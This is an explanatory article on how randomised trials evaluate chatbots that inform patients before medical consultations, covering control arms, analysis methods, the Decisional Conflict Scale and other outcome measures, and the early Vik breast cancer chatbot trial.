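# Randomised trials of chatbots that inform patients before a medical consultation

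## Why patients are informed before a visit, and how a trial tests a chatbot

A pre-visit chatbot is a program that patients talk with, usually by typing, in the hours or days before they see a clinician. It may explain a diagnosis, describe possible treatments, help patients prepare questions, or collect their medical history. Researchers test these chatbots in randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to the chatbot or to something else. They look at what patients understand, how satisfied they are, how uncertain they feel about a choice, and what happens in the consultation.

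The idea of preparing patients for a visit is much older than chatbots. It addresses some common complaints about ordinary care: the visit is short, much of the information comes too late to think about, and patients often don't know what to ask.

### Short visits and late information

Visit length varies a good deal by country. *Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026) pooled measurements from around the world and estimated that the average visit to a general practitioner (GP) lasts 13.4 minutes. Across all kinds of health worker, the average was 21.5 minutes in high-income countries and 8.6 in low-income ones, though the second figure is based on only four studies. An earlier review cited in that paper estimated that about half the world's people get five minutes or less with their primary care doctor. Visits can be short in wealthy countries too. In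 the UK, face-to-face GP consultations averaged a little over eight minutes from 2011 to 2019, according to *Trends in clinical workload in UK primary care 2005–2019*. *Consultation time and communication patterns in outpatient care* reported averages of about four to seven minutes in South Korean outpatient clinics, depending on the style of the conversation.

Patients also forget much of what they hear in that time, although the best-known figure for this is uncertain. Herath, Reid and colleagues (2023), in *Patient focused interventions and communication in the surgical clinic*, repeat the common claim that patients immediately forget 40–80% of what clinicians tell them. *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* cites the same range, but its own data did not confirm it. Its patients each had a single health problem and typically forgot one or two of four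 instructions. In *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, patients could immediately repeat only 27.8% of the statements that physicians had made to them at discharge. This lower recall is probably due in part to the number of items, since four instructions are easier to remember than the 37 or so separate statements that this percentage implies.

The problem of timing is clearest in consent to surgery. In *Patient's views of the consent process for groin hernia repair*, 38 of 61 patients signed the form on the day of the operation, but 39 said they would rather sign at the clinic visit beforehand. Of those who signed on the day, 66% said pain control had been explained to them, compared with 91% of those who signed in the clinic. The groups were small and not randomised, so the difference may have another cause. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients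 toward informed consent* covers 298 women who had obstetric or gynaecological surgery at an Ethiopian hospital. Of these, 206 gave consent immediately before the operation and 19 on the operating table, and for nearly half the process took under five minutes. Some of those operations were presumably urgent, but a patient who first hears about a risk at that point has no real chance to go away and think about it.

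Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) write in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* that patients who are anxious or who find medical information hard to follow struggle to put their concerns into words, remember details and decide on the spot which question matters most.

### Leaflets, question lists and decision aids

The simplest way to inform patients is with a leaflet or booklet, which describes a condition or an operation in the same words for every reader. A question prompt list gives patients ready-made questions to ask the clinician. A patient decision aid describes the options for one health decision and their likely results, and helps patients work out which results they care about. It can be a booklet, a video or an interactive program.

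Herath and colleagues' review covers 38 studies of these tools in surgical outpatient clinics, 35 of them trials of some kind. By each trial's own measures, 24 favoured the tool, 11 found no significant difference and none favoured the control. Decision aids had the best record, with favourable results in 14 of 19 trials, compared with 3 of 5 for educational materials and 3 of 6 for question prompt lists.

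Herath and colleagues pooled the studies that reported enough data. The tools raised patients' knowledge by 1.88 standard deviations and lowered decisional conflict, a patient's uncertainty about which option to choose, by 1.56. They found no significant effect on satisfaction or anxiety.

Those first two numbers are hard to take at face value. A gain of 1.88 standard deviations would put the average patient who got a tool above about 97% of the comparison group, which is a very large effect for a booklet or a video. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce, so the average may not apply to any particular clinic, and the review found some signs that trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In most of these studies the comparison group got standard care, sometimes with a placebo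 activity added, so the review is mostly evidence about whether a tool works better than standard care, and provides much less evidence about whether one tool works better than another.

The older tools have practical limits too. Tan and colleagues point out that good question prompt lists take clinicians time to write and cannot adapt to each patient. They say these lists also often assume a confirmed diagnosis or a confident reader. Patients who search the web have to interpret what they find on their own.

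### How many people already ask a chatbot first

Many patients now prepare with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, whether or not their clinic offers anything. The most direct figures come from *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese), a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. A quarter had ever used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards. Because the 59% covers only recent users, multiplying it by the quarter would not give the share of all adults who prepare this way.

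More recent surveys suggest that using chatbots for health is common, but they do not directly measure how many people use them to prepare for a consultation. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, June 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Preparing for an appointment was not among the eight. The closest were learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22%) and deciding whether to see a doctor (15%). In a July 2026 YouGov survey, 19% of US adults agreed that AI helps them prepare before speaking to a healthcare professional, but this measures opinion of AI more than how many people use it this way.

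British figures are similar. In the survey for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), 25% of adults had used a chatbot for health advice as well as contacting a GP or another part of the National Health Service, and 15% had used one instead.

Kikuchi and colleagues report that 44% of US adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. A trial that recruits through a phone app will therefore tend to enrol a different group of people from one that recruits in, say, a cataract clinic.

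### What a pre-visit chatbot does, and how it works

The simplest chatbots explain what the condition is, what the scan involves and how long recovery takes. A chatbot that also sets out the options and their likely results serves as a decision aid. Others help patients build a list of questions, as an interactive version of the prompt list. The visit-preparation chatbot that Tan and colleagues built at Google asks about the coming appointment, then helps the patient build this list, and keeps a written summary during the conversation.

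Taking a history differs from informing patients because the patient gives the information to the clinician. Clinics have long used paper or digital questionnaires for this. In *Beyond the Waiting Room*, patients complained to Li, Gross and colleagues that such forms were too simple to be useful, or long and full of questions that did not apply to them. At a walk-in clinic near Toronto, Li and colleagues tried out a chatbot that asked about the reason for the visit and the patient's medical background, and was instructed not to make medical recommendations.

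Some chatbots both collect information from patients and inform them. AMIE, studied in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), took patients' histories up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then gave them possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Doctors received the transcript beforehand, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

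A chatbot that only explains things to patients can improve a consultation only through its effect on the patient. If the clinician also gets a summary, the consultation may go better even if the patient has learned nothing, and a test of the patient's knowledge would not detect that benefit.

Chatbots also differ in how they produce their answers. A scripted chatbot picks from answers that people wrote in advance. Patients press buttons, or type a question that the program matches to its closest entry. Clinicians can check every answer before any patient sees it, but a question nobody foresaw gets a stock reply or a poor match.

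A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text and writes each reply afresh. It can follow up a vague answer or simplify an explanation on request. Li and colleagues note that predefined conversation flows cannot improvise in this way. However, nobody can approve an LLM's replies beforehand. Two patients who ask the same thing may read different answers, and one of those answers may be wrong.

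Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for keeping an LLM's answers closer to approved material. When a patient asks a question, the program searches a chosen set of documents, such as the hospital's own leaflets. It passes the best-matching passages to the model with the question, and the model answers from them. Errors are still possible because the search can fetch the wrong passage or the model can misstate what a passage says.

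### Why a comparison group, and what patients cannot help knowing

In the Gallup survey, 46% of people who had used AI for health information said it made them more confident when talking with a provider. The AMIE study found high satisfaction among its 100 patients, whose attitudes to AI improved after they used the chatbot. Neither result shows what would have happened without the chatbot. People who choose to prepare may be more confident anyway, and volunteers for an AI study may be more easily satisfied. The AMIE study had a single arm, meaning that every patient used the chatbot, so it cannot show how much of their satisfaction was due to AMIE. This design was enough to look for safety problems, and the human supervisors watching each conversation never had to stop one.

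A randomised trial deals with this by randomly assigning patients to the chatbot or to a control arm, a comparison group that does not get it. With enough patients, the groups will be alike on average in age, schooling, anxiety and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what they received.

A difference between the groups may still not come from the chatbot's information. In a drug trial, the control group can take an identical dummy pill, so that patients are "blind" to their group. In a chatbot trial, patients know whether they used the chatbot or read a leaflet. Those who used the chatbot may rate everything a little higher out of goodwill or because they expect it to help, and those who got the leaflet may feel disappointed. This affects ratings of satisfaction and self-rated understanding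 (patients' own judgement of how well they understand) more than it affects scores on a test with right and wrong answers.

Some blinding is still possible. Patients can be unaware of which chatbot they are using. In the Toronto study, every patient expected a fully automated chatbot, but a medical professional typed the replies for about half of them. Researchers can also blind the people who measure the outcomes. The clinicians who rated conversations for Tan and colleagues did not know the study's design. Another option is to measure something that leaves little room for opinion. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, the plan for two trials of AI-written plain-language summaries, has an assistant time each consultation. The planners do not assume that shorter is better, because informed patients may need fewer basic explanations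 but may also ask more questions.

### Four control arms and an invented clinic

A finding that a chatbot did better than the control means little unless the reader knows what the control patients received. Trials of pre-visit chatbots use four main kinds of control arm, and an invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose a clinic prepares patients for gallbladder surgery. In the chatbot arm, an assistant sits with each patient for ten minutes while the patient questions a chatbot on a tablet. Patients in every arm then take a knowledge test scored from 0 to 100. To find out what causes any gain in scores, the clinic runs three comparison arms, each of which leaves out one more part of the chatbot session than the one before.

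| Arm | What patients get | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Ten minutes with the assistant and the chatbot | 65 |
| Leaflet with company | Ten minutes with the assistant and a leaflet containing the same facts | 61 |
| Company only | Ten minutes with the assistant, talking about the journey and parking | 53 |
| Usual care | The normal appointment letter | 50 |

The chatbot beats usual care by 15 points. Three of these come from extra attention, since patients who merely had company scored 53. Another eight come from content, the facts about the operation, which a leaflet can carry equally well. Only the last four come from interactivity, the chance to ask and get an answer. (The sum assumes that the ingredients simply add up. In reality company might also make people read the leaflet more carefully.)

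Hardly any real trials have all these arms. A trial with usual care as its only control would report the 15-point difference but could not separate it into its parts. Usual care is still the right comparison for a clinic that currently offers nothing and wants to know whether the whole package is worth having. But usual care differs from place to place. In the hernia study, 53 of the 61 patients had routinely received a leaflet, so usual care there already included written information. Usual care is also changing, because some patients in any usual-care arm will now ask ChatGPT on their own.

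A leaflet control gives patients written information in place of the chatbot. If both arms receive the same facts and the same attention, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of interactivity. If the invented clinic had simply posted its leaflet, those patients would have scored about 58, and nearly half of the chatbot's seven-point lead would have been due to the assistant's attention. A thin or outdated leaflet also inflates the lead, because part of it then comes from the chatbot's better content rather than from conversation.

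When the control is a clinician's teaching, the trial tests whether a chatbot can stand in for the clinician. Both arms offer information, a chance to ask questions and some attention, so there is little reason to expect a large gap. If a nurse's ten-minute talk brought the gallbladder patients to 66, one point above the chatbot, the result could still be excellent news for a clinic short of nurses, even though the chatbot did not outperform the nurse.

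The remaining option is to give the control group another chatbot. Tan and colleagues' control chatbot used the same LLM and app as their visit-preparation chatbot, but its hidden instructions were much shorter. This comparison isolates the effect of the conversation's design, and both groups experience the novelty of talking to an AI. It doesn't show whether either chatbot is better than a leaflet or than nothing.

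### Who counts, and what counts as success

Patients do not always use the chatbot a trial assigns them. Suppose the clinic assigns 200 patients to the chatbot and 80 decline it. The 120 who accept are probably keener and would have averaged 54 without it, while the other 80 would have averaged 44. The average for all 200 would then have been 50, the same as in the usual-care group. The chatbot raises its users' average by 15 points, to 69, and does nothing for the rest. Comparing only its users with the whole usual-care group gives a difference of 19 points, four of which come from the users' keenness.

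An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing all patients in the groups they were randomised to, whether or not they used the chatbot. Here the chatbot arm averages 59 and the gain is nine points. That is a fair estimate of the effect of offering the chatbot, but it is lower than the effect on someone who uses it. Many trials use a "modified" version that leaves some patients out. Tan and colleagues, for example, analysed only people who had held a substantive health conversation with their assigned chatbot. If different sorts of people gave up early on each chatbot, the remaining groups are no longer quite as comparable as randomisation made them.

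Most trials are superiority trials, which test whether one approach is better than the other. Researchers calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences between the approaches that fits the data reasonably well, and claim superiority if the whole range lies on one side of zero. A non-inferiority trial is designed to show that a new approach is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. An equivalence trial is designed to show that the two approaches differ by less than such a margin in either direction.

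In a trial where the nurse's talk scores 66 and the chatbot 65, with a margin of five points, the chatbot is both non-inferior and equivalent to the talk if the confidence interval for the difference runs from four points worse to two points better. A smaller trial might find the same one-point difference with an interval from eight points worse to six points better. It could correctly report "no significant difference", but it would not have shown equivalence or non-inferiority, because a loss of eight points would still fit the data. Small trials that aim to show superiority and fail often produce results like this, and readers easily mistake them for proof that the chatbot is as good as the clinician.

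The margin is a judgement about how much loss patients can bear in exchange for greater convenience or lower cost, and a generous margin makes success easy. When many patients skip the talk or chatbot they were assigned, an intention-to-treat analysis still counts them in their assigned groups, which makes the two groups' average results more similar. This makes it harder to show that the chatbot is better in a superiority trial, but easier to show that it is close enough in a non-inferiority or equivalence trial. Careful researchers therefore also report the result for patients who received what the trial assigned them.

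## How understanding, satisfaction and decisional conflict are measured

Researchers can measure understanding, satisfaction and decisional conflict in several ways, and their choice can determine whether a chatbot appears to work. Most researchers use the same questionnaire for decisional conflict, but there is no standard measure of satisfaction or understanding.

### The Decisional Conflict Scale

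In the 1970s the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann used "decisional conflict" to mean wanting both to accept and to refuse the same option. They thought people often make mistakes because they want to end the stress of a hard choice quickly. Nurses took up the idea, and in 1988 a North American association added it to its list of nursing diagnoses, as Pozzar, Berry and Hong recount in *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* (2019).

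Annette O'Connor, a Canadian nursing researcher, built the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) because researchers lacked a way to evaluate decision aids. In her *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), 909 people deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening completed the scale, and some completed it again two weeks later. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (2019) covers 394 articles with data from the scale, and most of the studies used it to evaluate some form of decision support.

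O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993) for the Decisional Conflict Scale explains that some uncertainty comes from the decision itself. If surgery and waiting both carry serious risks, anyone would hesitate. But people hesitate more when they feel uninformed, unsupported or pressured, or are unclear about what matters to them. A leaflet or a chatbot might change those feelings, even though it cannot change the risks.

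The scale has 16 statements grouped into five subscales. Patients first say which option they prefer, but this answer does not count towards the score. They then rate each statement as "strongly agree" (0), "agree" (1), "neither" (2), "disagree" (3) or "strongly disagree" (4). The table shows the answers of an invented patient with gallstones, who can have her gallbladder removed or wait to see whether the pain returns. She leans towards surgery but knows little about either option.

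| Subscale | Statements, in brief | Her answers | Subscale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | I know the options; their benefits; their risks and side effects | 2, 3, 3 | 8 ÷ 3 × 25 = 66.7 |
| Values clarity | I am clear which benefits matter most to me; which risks matter most; whether benefits or risks matter more | 2, 2, 2 | 6 ÷ 3 × 25 = 50.0 |
| Support | I have enough support; I am choosing without pressure; I have enough advice | 1, 0, 2 | 3 ÷ 3 × 25 = 25.0 |
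| Uncertainty | I am clear about the best choice; I feel sure; the decision is easy | 1, 1, 2 | 4 ÷ 3 × 25 = 33.3 |
| Effective decision | My choice is informed; it shows what is important to me; I expect to stick with it; I am satisfied with it | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 ÷ 4 × 25 = 31.3 |

Her 16 answers add up to 26, an average of 1.625. Multiplying that average by 25 gives her total score, 40.6 on a scale from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extremely high conflict). Higher scores are worse on every subscale, so her 66.7 on "informed" means that she feels rather uninformed.

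In O'Connor's usual interpretation, people who score below 25 tend to go ahead with their decision, while people who score above 37.5 tend to delay it or feel unsure about carrying it out. The gallstone patient is in the upper band. Someone who answers "agree" to all sixteen items scores exactly 25, and 37.5 is halfway between the scores for answering "agree" throughout and "neither" throughout. The cut-offs are rough guides for an individual, since moving one answer by one step changes the total by about 1.6 points, and lowering two answers by one step each would take this patient out of the upper band.

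Published scores need care because researchers calculate them differently. Some report an average from 1 to 5, on which the gallstone patient would score 2.6. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25 converts this average to the 0-to-100 scale. Others add up the answers without converting them. The four "effective decision" statements make sense only to someone who has decided, and Pozzar and colleagues note that researchers give them only to such people. On the first 12 statements alone, the gallstone patient would score 43.8. This matters for pre-visit chatbots because many patients will not have decided before they see the clinician.

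Decisional conflict scores also depend on when patients fill in the scale. *Decisional Conflict Scale Findings among Patients and Surrogates Making Health Decisions* (Garvelink, Boland and Klein, 2019) found that scores fell soon after people used decision support, but that after more than six months they had risen again or stayed the same. A score from the waiting room is therefore not directly comparable with one from two weeks after the consultation. Most of the studies in *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* did not report when in the decision patients filled in the scale.

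Garvelink and colleagues also found that patients facing treatment decisions started at an average of only about 30, so many are fairly close to the "agree to everything" score before anyone helps them. Researchers call it a floor effect when scores start so low that a treatment has little room to lower them. O'Neill, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Decision Aid for Patients With Low‐Risk Thyroid Cancer*, recorded averages of 17 after patients used a paper decision aid and 12 after the web version. A group that starts at 12 can improve by at most 12 points.

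### The low-literacy version and the SURE screen

Pozzar and colleagues put the original statements at an eighth-grade reading level, about that of a 13-year-old. O'Connor's low-literacy version replaces them with ten questions, such as "Do you know the benefits of each option?", which patients answer with "yes" (0), "unsure" (2) or "no" (4). It drops the "effective decision" group, one statement on values and one on uncertainty. The score is again the average answer multiplied by 25.

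The simpler answers make the scale less precise. Pozzar and colleagues took the full-scale answers of 473 men with early prostate cancer and merged the five possible responses into three, so that "agree" counted the same as "strongly agree". This alone lowered the men's average score for feeling uninformed from 38.2 to 31.4, and their score for unclear values from 34.9 to 25.2. The merged format also measured low levels of conflict imprecisely, and the real low-literacy version, which another 365 men had completed, was imprecise at both ends of the range. A trial that uses the low-literacy version may miss an improvement in patients who had only mild conflict to begin with.

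Both versions of the scale measure support poorly. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a subscale correlate (the maximum is 1), was at least 0.85 for the other subscales, but 0.57 for support on the full scale and 0.34 on the low-literacy version. Even very conflicted men usually reported that they had enough support and felt no pressure. If a chatbot trial finds no change in support, these questions may therefore have failed to detect one.

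SURE is a much shorter test for everyday clinical use. Patients answer four yes-or-no questions about whether they feel **s**ure about the best choice, **u**nderstand the benefits and risks, are clear about which **r**isks and benefits matter most to them, and have enough support and advice (**e**ncouragement). Each "yes" earns a point, so a higher score means less conflict, the opposite of the DCS. A score of 4 means no conflict, and 3 or less is a warning sign.

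SURE works reasonably well as a screen. In *Validation of SURE, a Four-Item Clinical Checklist for Detecting Decisional Conflict*, 654 patients who had seen a doctor about a respiratory infection completed both SURE and the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS). SURE flagged 94% of those with high conflict on the DCS and correctly cleared 90% of the others. But only about 5% of the patients had high conflict, so these figures imply that roughly two in three of those flagged did not have it. This is tolerable in a clinic, because a flag only prompts the clinician to ask a few more questions.

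SURE is less suitable for comparing two groups in a trial because many patients score so high that there is little room for improvement (a ceiling effect). Of 1,474 patients facing treatment decisions whose answers O'Connor reports, 67% already had the full four points. In *Piloting of a Decision Aid for Recurrent Tonsillitis* (Hill, Ah‐See and Moffat, 2025), patients who used the decision aid averaged 3.93 out of 4 soon after the consultation, so even a far better aid could hardly have raised the average. (The paper's table gives the usual-care group's average at that point as 8.85, which is impossible on this scale and presumably a misprint.) The pilot found no significant difference between the groups, but with 19 patients in each and scores this high, it could have detected only a very large one.

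### What older decision aids achieve

Trials of decision aids suggest roughly how large an effect a chatbot might have. The latest review from Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and compares decision aids with usual care, defined broadly enough to include general information.

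| Outcome | Average effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (0–100) | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Feeling uninformed (DCS subscale) | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Unclear values (DCS subscale) | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |
| Length of consultation, aid used beforehand | No clear difference | 5 |

The knowledge gain is roughly one more correct answer on a ten-question test. This is much smaller than the 1.88 standard deviations that Herath and colleagues calculated for surgical clinics, but it is a better guide because it comes from far more trials. The finding on consultation length is weak because it comes from only 420 people, and the data are consistent with anything from eight minutes saved to two minutes added.

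*The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality* (Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie, 2018) cites an average reduction of 7.2 points in the total DCS score across 42 trials in the review's 2017 edition. For one patient, that means four or five of the 16 answers each moving by one step. What counts as a large reduction is partly a matter of convention. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 points on a 100-point scale as the smallest difference that matters to patients, and the average reduction is below that.

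Researchers often express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. O'Connor's group usually plans its studies to detect a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. In Chen and colleagues' 30 trials with cancer patients, decision aids lowered decisional conflict by 0.23 standard deviations. According to O'Connor, differences in the total score tend to be small, about 0.2 to 0.3, when the comparison group gets another form of support instead of usual care. A chatbot should therefore be expected to show a smaller benefit on this scale when compared with a good leaflet than when compared with usual care.

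*A randomized controlled trial to evaluate innovative decision support* (Westerbeek, Linn and colleagues, 2025) found a large effect in Dutch general practice. The trial included 84 patients, aged 78 on average, whose medication put them at risk of falling. In the intervention group, software suggested medication changes to the GP, and patients had a website with information about falls and a list of questions they could ask. GPs in the control group held the same kind of consultation with only a paper list of risky drugs.

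Two weeks after the consultation, the average DCS score was 27.4 in the intervention group and 39.1 in the control group, a difference of 11.7 points. To standardise it, one first combines the spread of scores in the two groups. The standard deviations were 15.37 among the 41 intervention patients and 9.93 among the 43 controls:

√[(40 × 15.37² + 42 × 9.93²) ÷ 82] ≈ 12.87

Dividing the 11.7 points by 12.87 gives 0.91 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average intervention patient would have less conflict than about 82% of the control group. Dividing by the control group's standard deviation alone would give 1.18, because the groups differed so much in spread.

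This effect is two to three times the size that O'Connor's group plans for, so it deserves some caution. Westerbeek and colleagues randomised six practices, not individual patients, so the result depends on only seven GPs, who were probably more motivated than most. The effect held in an analysis by practice and when they left out one control GP with unusual prescribing habits. But they could not separate the effect of the website from that of the software, or from that of the short lecture on shared decisions that the intervention GPs watched. A chatbot that only talks to patients should not be expected to match this figure. Even with all that support, the intervention group's average remained slightly above 25.

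### Satisfied with the visit, the tool or the decision

"Satisfaction" in a trial report may refer to satisfaction with the chatbot, the consultation or the treatment decision. These can differ for the same patient, who might enjoy using the chatbot and be happy with the choice of operation but resent the surgeon for rushing the consultation.

Visit satisfaction is how content a patient is with the consultation. Validated questionnaires that measure it include the Medical Interview Satisfaction Scale and the Consultation Satisfaction Questionnaire. Both cover several aspects of the visit, such as how well the doctor explained things and how comfortable the patient felt. Westerbeek and colleagues instead asked patients for a single grade from 1 to 10 for the quality of communication. The average grade was 8.8 in the intervention group and 7.5 in the control group.

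Tool satisfaction is how content a patient is with the chatbot or other aid. In the Ottawa acceptability questionnaire, patients rate whether the material was clear, balanced and the right length. In Graham and O'Connor's *Preparation for Decision Making Scale* (1995), they rate how far it helped with tasks such as recognising that there is a decision to make and weighing the pros and cons. The System Usability Scale measures ease of use for software in general. A usual-care group that received no material cannot answer any of these questionnaires, so trials can use them only to compare a chatbot with other material, such as a leaflet or another chatbot.

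Patients also tend to be satisfied with whatever tool they are given. In O'Neill and colleagues' thyroid study, 32 of 33 patients found the paper decision aid useful, as did all 22 who reviewed the web version. Such answers can reveal a bad tool but rarely distinguish a good one from a very good one. Patients also don't necessarily agree with experts about quality. In Tan and colleagues' trial, patients' ratings did not correlate with clinicians'.

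Researchers usually measure satisfaction with the decision itself using the Satisfaction With Decision Scale. *Preference Elicitation and Treatment Decision-Making Among Men Diagnosed With Prostate Cancer* (Diefenbach, Marziliano and colleagues, 2023) used a nine-item form of it alongside the DCS to compare a short interactive decision aid with a much longer one. In both groups, decisional conflict fell over the first six weeks and satisfaction rose between six weeks and three months. The trial had no usual-care group, so the effect of the aids can't be separated from the effect of time, during which most men will have settled on a treatment.

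Satisfaction with the decision seems hard to shift. Chen and colleagues found a pooled effect of only 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.91 for knowledge. The confidence interval for satisfaction ran from 0.42 worse to 0.48 better, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The small effect may be partly because people come to terms with whatever they have chosen.

Researchers often write their own Likert item instead of using a validated questionnaire. Patients rate a statement such as "The chatbot helped me prepare" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A single item is quick and sometimes detects a real difference, as Westerbeek and colleagues' single grade may have done. But one misunderstood word can affect the whole result, and there are no other items to check it against. Patients also tend to agree with positively worded statements, which pushes scores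 towards the maximum. And because nobody else has used the item, readers can't tell whether an average of 4.3 out of 5 is good.

Analysing questionnaire items one by one also raises the risk of false positives. Hill and colleagues compared their groups on eight statements at two points in time, which makes 16 tests. Only one was significant, on whether patients felt that the health professional favoured one option. At the usual 5% threshold, 16 tests will produce nearly one false positive on average if the decision aid has no effect. A validated scale avoids much of this problem by combining its items into one score.

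### Knowing and feeling informed

Researchers test knowledge with factual questions, such as how long most patients stay in hospital or which complications can follow the operation, and usually report the percentage answered correctly. The "informed" subscale of the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) measures only whether patients feel that they know the options, benefits and risks.

People cannot notice that they lack a fact they have never heard of, so a patient who doesn't know that gallbladder surgery can injure the bile duct may sincerely report knowing all the risks. Patients tend to rate their own knowledge highly. In the SURE data that O'Connor reports for eight conditions, 89% to 99% of patients, depending on the condition, answered "yes" when asked whether they knew the benefits and risks of each option, but only 59% to 80% felt sure about the best choice.

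No single knowledge test suits every condition, so researchers usually write a new one, and the people who write the questions may also have built the chatbot. If the test covers exactly the facts that the chatbot explains and the control leaflet leaves out, the chatbot group will almost inevitably score higher. If the test is too easy, many patients in both groups will score near the maximum, which can hide a difference between them. On a true-or-false test, a patient who knows nothing will get about half the answers right by guessing. A test taken straight after the chatbot session is also a weaker guide to what patients will remember in the consultation than one taken a few days later.

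A perfect score on a knowledge test doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the choice should also fit what the patient wants. Sepucha (2013) describes a set of questionnaires with separate scores for the patient's knowledge, whether the treatment matches the patient's goals, and how much clinicians involved the patient.

### Can a low conflict score mean false confidence?

If the DCS measures feelings, a chatbot could lower the score by making patients more confident without making them better informed. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the gallstone patient that surgery is the only sensible option. She may feel informed, sure and satisfied, and her score would then fall steeply. This would be counted as an improvement, although a knowledge test would reveal her misunderstanding. The risk is greater with an LLM than with a leaflet because an LLM's errors can be as fluent as its correct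 answers.

The scale's original validation gives this worry some support. People who scored higher on a knowledge test reported less decisional conflict, but the correlation was only −0.16, so knowledge accounted for under 3% of the variation in DCS scores. The participants were deciding about vaccination and screening, and the link may be stronger for harder decisions.

Kaltoft and colleagues object to the scale for a different reason, which they call a "false clarity" bias. When two options are about equally good for a patient, an accurate decision aid should leave the patient unsure. The three "uncertainty" statements count this as a failure, so aids that make the choice look clearer than it is score better. In 5 of the 20 trials Kaltoft and colleagues examined, decision aid users were *more* uncertain than people who received usual care, and in 3 of those 5 they also felt better informed.

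Suppose an accurate chatbot teaches the gallstone patient that the choice between surgery and waiting is closer than she thought. The sum of her "informed" answers improves from 8 to 3, "values" from 6 to 4 and "support" from 3 to 2, but "uncertainty" worsens from 4 to 9 and "effective decision" from 5 to 8. Her answers still sum to 26, so her total score is still 40.6. A trial that reported only totals would show no effect, although she has learned a good deal.

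Kaltoft and colleagues quote a defence of the scale by Misra-Hebert and Kattan, who accept that conflict is part of making a rational decision but think it should be temporary and end in certainty about the choice. This does not really answer the objection, because some choices remain close however long a patient thinks about them. The defence still has practical merit, because the gallstone patient will eventually have to choose, and if she stays torn she may put off an operation she needs.

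A better defence of the scale is that it predicts things that matter. O'Connor reports that it distinguishes people who make decisions from people who delay them, and that high scores are associated with later regret. O'Connor also cites a master's thesis by Qiao Sun in which people were three times as likely to fail a knowledge test for every extra unit of conflict (presumably one step on the 1-to-5 version, or 25 points out of 100). Low conflict and good knowledge therefore tend to go together. But this is a pattern across people, most of whom became confident in ordinary ways, so it cannot show that a particular chatbot raised both confidence and knowledge.

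The scale's defenders can also point out that its manual describes it as a measure of "personal perceptions", and that O'Connor never offered it as a knowledge test. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Evaluation Measures* lists knowledge as a separate measure. International guidance on decision aids, quoted by Dowie in *Measures of Decision Aid Quality*, likewise calls for evidence that the aid improves both the process of deciding, which includes feeling informed, and the quality of the choice.

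That answer works for a trial that uses both kinds of measure. The Cochrane review found that decision aids raised tested knowledge and also made people feel better informed, so false confidence is unlikely to explain the aids' overall results. A chatbot trial that reports only the DCS lacks this evidence against false confidence. Trials in urogynaecology and joint replacement have already used the scale with LLM chatbots, and their results are easier to trust when they include a knowledge test or the separate subscale scores as well as the total.

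## Cancer information and genetic counselling: Vik, PROSCA and the hereditary-cancer chatbots

Some of the first randomised trials of patient-information chatbots involved people who had cancer, might have it, or had a family history of it. Most of the chatbots were scripted, and most of the researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot could take over some of the explaining that clinicians do.

### Vik: twelve questions about breast cancer

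The French company Wefight built Vik, a free chatbot for people with breast cancer and their relatives, several years before ChatGPT. Vik used machine learning to identify the topic of each message and assembled a reply from matching modules. In *A Chatbot Versus Physicians to Provide Information for Patients With Breast Cancer*, Bibault, Chaix and colleagues (2019) described their trial of Vik as the first rigorous assessment of a chatbot for informing cancer patients. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but reviews still cite it as evidence that chatbots can match doctors.

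The researchers asked the chatbot Vik and a committee of a surgeon, a medical oncologist and a radiotherapist the 12 questions that people most often asked Vik. A second group of physicians checked both sets of answers for errors. In late 2018, 142 women in treatment or remission each read one of the two sets online, 71 per set, without knowing where the answers came from.

The women then rated the information on 21 items adapted from a standard European questionnaire for cancer patients (the EORTC QLQ-INFO25), each scored from 1 to 4. An average of 3 or more (above 3, according to the paper's abstract) counted as a success. Vik would count as non-inferior if its success rate was no more than 10 percentage points below the physicians'.

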